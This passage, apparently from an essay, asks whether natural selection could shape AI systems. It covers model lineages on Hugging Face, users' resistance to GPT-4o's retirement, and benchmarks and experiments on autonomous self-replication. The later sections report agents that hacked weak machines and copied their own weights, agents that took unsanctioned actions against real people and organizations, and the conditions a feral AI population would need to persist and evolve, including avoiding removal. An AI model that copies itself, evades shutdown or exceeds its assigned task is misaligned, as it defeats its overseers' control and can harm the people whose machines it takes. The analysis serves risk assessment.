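The same pattern appears in individual traits. Derivatives had a different license from their parent in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, and a different task in 23%. The license changes were mostly from restrictive commercial licenses toward permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues found an order of the 20 most common licenses that fits 84% of the changes, compared with about half if the changes were random. Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation is half as long on average. About 30% of derivatives have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

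Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But the trends aren't evidence of selection. Laufer and colleagues measured how child models differ from their parents, which Price's equation separates from selection. A drift toward permissive licenses would appear in their data even if models with permissive licenses had no more descendants than others, because people edit the license when they publish a new version.

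The traits are also very different from values. Metadata records what a developer wrote about a model, and a model listed as English-only may still answer in Chinese. Laufer and colleagues did not examine weights or behavior, and they note that many related models have no recorded link. Some of the resemblance may come from the website, since changes to its forms and templates alter what developers report.

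Behavior is almost certainly heritable to some degree, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. But a trait that matters for safety can disappear in one generation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that people can remove safeguards from openly available models quickly and cheaply.

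Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as lineages mix. On Hugging Face, models merged from two or more parents are much rarer than other derivatives, so weights mostly descend along separate branches. Ideas and training data can still pass between branches, but the trees don't record this.

### Where variation comes from

Exact copies of a model supply no heritable variation. Some will happen to give better answers than others, because a language model picks its words partly at random, but they have nothing different to pass on.

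Copying errors won't produce much variation among AI systems either, because computers correct most of them. That variation has to come from changes that somebody or something makes, on purpose or as a side effect of other work.

Fine-tuning is the most thorough source of variation because it can alter almost any disposition, but it requires data and computing power. Editing an agent's instructions requires almost none of either, and the agent and each of its copies can do it alone if they have access to the file. An agent's memory changes whenever it writes down what worked, without anyone deciding to change it. Agents that copied their instructions and memories along with their weights would therefore vary and pass on the differences, even if their weights never changed.

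An agent can copy its notes into its offspring, whereas a rabbit that learns to avoid a particular field can't pass the lesson on through its genes. Useful tricks, including tricks for avoiding removal, could therefore spread quickly in a population of such agents.

### Copying by developers and users

Reproduction on Hugging Face is very unequal. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings. A parent with *n* children accounts for *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

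2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072 ≈ 1,250.

A small number of models produce most of the next generation. If each parent instead had two or three children, the answer would be one or two.

This satisfies Lewontin's third condition, but people make all the copies. A developer picks a parent model because it is good, cheap, well known or free to use commercially. The models contribute only by performing well.

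Companies also decide how long a model stays in use, and users can influence the decision. In August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it announced it would shut down GPT-4o, an older model that some people found warm and others sycophantic. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI would keep GPT-4o for paying customers and watch how many people used it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

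When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement at the end of January, it said that some paying users had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. That figure probably understates how attached people were, because only paying users had access to the model. Users protested a second time, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

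Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. This is an example of Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will become hard to switch off when they are part of people's personal lives or have human traits that appeal to compassion. It also shows how weak that pressure can be, since OpenAI had a newer model to sell and retired GPT-4o over the objections of its most devoted users.

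The episode is weak evidence of what GPT-4o wanted, if it wanted anything, because people did all the protesting. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, notes that people also form strong feelings for cars and houses, and such feelings don't show that a car wants its owner to keep it. In the example of the travel-booking agents, the copy-seeker and the pleaser earned the same ratings, and either could have inspired the same devotion. Better evidence would come from comparing the model's behavior when its own future was at stake with its behavior at other times. If GPT-4o had urged users to campaign against its retirement but not against the retirement of other products, that would suggest an aim of its own.

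GPT-4o's style persisted after the model left ChatGPT. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personality of two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so developers deliberately carried a popular trait forward. Some users tried to build replacements on their own computers, using GPT-4o to train them. Such a replacement would inherit the model's style by imitation, without receiving any of its weights. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers could still use the original through the company's programming interface. The same page says that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o did.

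Users' attachment to AI models could become a stronger influence on which models survive. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK by the UK AI Security Institute, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When the companion service Character.AI went down one day in June, users posted to its Reddit forum at more than 30 times the usual rate.

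### Copying without people

Selection by reproduction requires systems that can copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute measures skills needed for this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of what an AI would need to do to spread across the internet, such as buying computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

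The models were better at the early stages, like obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The tests also simplify the real tasks. The institute thought that the models, all released by October 2025, were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

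A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages will pass all four about 13% of the time. That low rate is reassuring only if failure has consequences. An agent that can keep retrying without consequences will eventually succeed, while one that risks discovery at every attempt may be stopped before it succeeds.

*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, counts a model as replicating itself only if the copy runs and can persist in different computing environments. Its tests found significant obstacles to replication in openly available and proprietary models, which had trouble keeping track of what they were doing over a long task and making decisions when several agents worked together.

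A more worrying result came in May 2026, when the American group Palisade Research reported that AI agents had broken into vulnerable computers, copied model weights onto them and started working copies that continued the attack. The models it tested included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that this was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI.

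Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from its measurements. In the simulation, one Claude Opus agent became 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit. The simulation assumes an endless supply of targets. The real test computers had weak defenses, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AIs getting out of control.

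On October 12, Anthropic published experiments with smaller models and poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could manage many of the steps of replication but struggled to complete them all, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models did complete them, in simplified tests that left out some security measures. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but progress on the hardest steps may not follow that trend.

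All of these results concern ability. People set the agents the task in Palisade's experiment and in RepliBench, and the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously. The evidence on whether agents are inclined to exceed their instructions has since changed. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The incident is evidence that some current agents will act outside a test without permission, but not that they will copy themselves. An agent might also copy itself if that helped with its assignment, for the reasons Omohundro gives, even without a history of natural selection.

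### What a feral population would still need

Boudry and Friederich point out that unsupervised copying would lead to natural selection only if there were also a source of variation. Of the conditions for selection, experiments so far have come closest to meeting the first, copying. For selection by reproduction to change what AIs value, the copies would also have to persist, find resources, pass on their differences and go through many generations.

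Persistence can be put in numbers. Suppose each escaped copy makes *r* new copies a day, and defenders take an average of *T* days to find and remove it. Each copy then leaves *rT* copies, and the population grows only if

*rT* > 1.

Persistence matters as much as copying. An agent that makes one copy every ten days and lasts five days leaves half a copy on average, so its line soon dies out. If it lasts 20 days, it leaves two, and the line can grow. Anthropic expects the replicators it describes to spread slowly, so each copy would have to survive a long time. It also warns that they would be hard to shut down because they have no central off switch. Persistence was one of the weakest skills in the institute's tests.

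Resources limit how large a copy can be and how many there are. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 15 gigabytes even after heavy compression, which is more memory than most household devices have. Smaller models fit more easily but are less capable. Palisade's simulated agent doubled in number about every 53 minutes, and at that rate it would fill 1,000 vulnerable machines in about nine hours. After that, a copy could gain a machine only by taking it from another copy or by finding one that the rest could not use. Hendrycks' worry about selfishness applies most directly at this stage, because copies begin to benefit from harming rivals.

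But 13,000 identical copies have no variation for selection to act on. To evolve, the copies would need to edit their instructions, keep separate memories or retrain their weights, and the changes would have to help them spread and pass intact to their offspring. Most changes to a working agent would probably do nothing or make it worse. A criminal who released such agents might supply better variants, and people would then still be directing part of the evolution, though with little control over the copies already released.

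The number of generations needed is large by the standards of present AI. In the earlier example, a selfish variant with a 10% advantage took about 96 generations to rise from 1% of a population to 99%. If one doubling counts as a generation, that would take three and a half days at the speed of Palisade's simulation, and nearly two years for agents that doubled once a week. Most family trees on Hugging Face are much shallower. By Laufer and colleagues' counts, only about a fifth of fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a great-grandparent. The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations, and people chose the parents in all of them.
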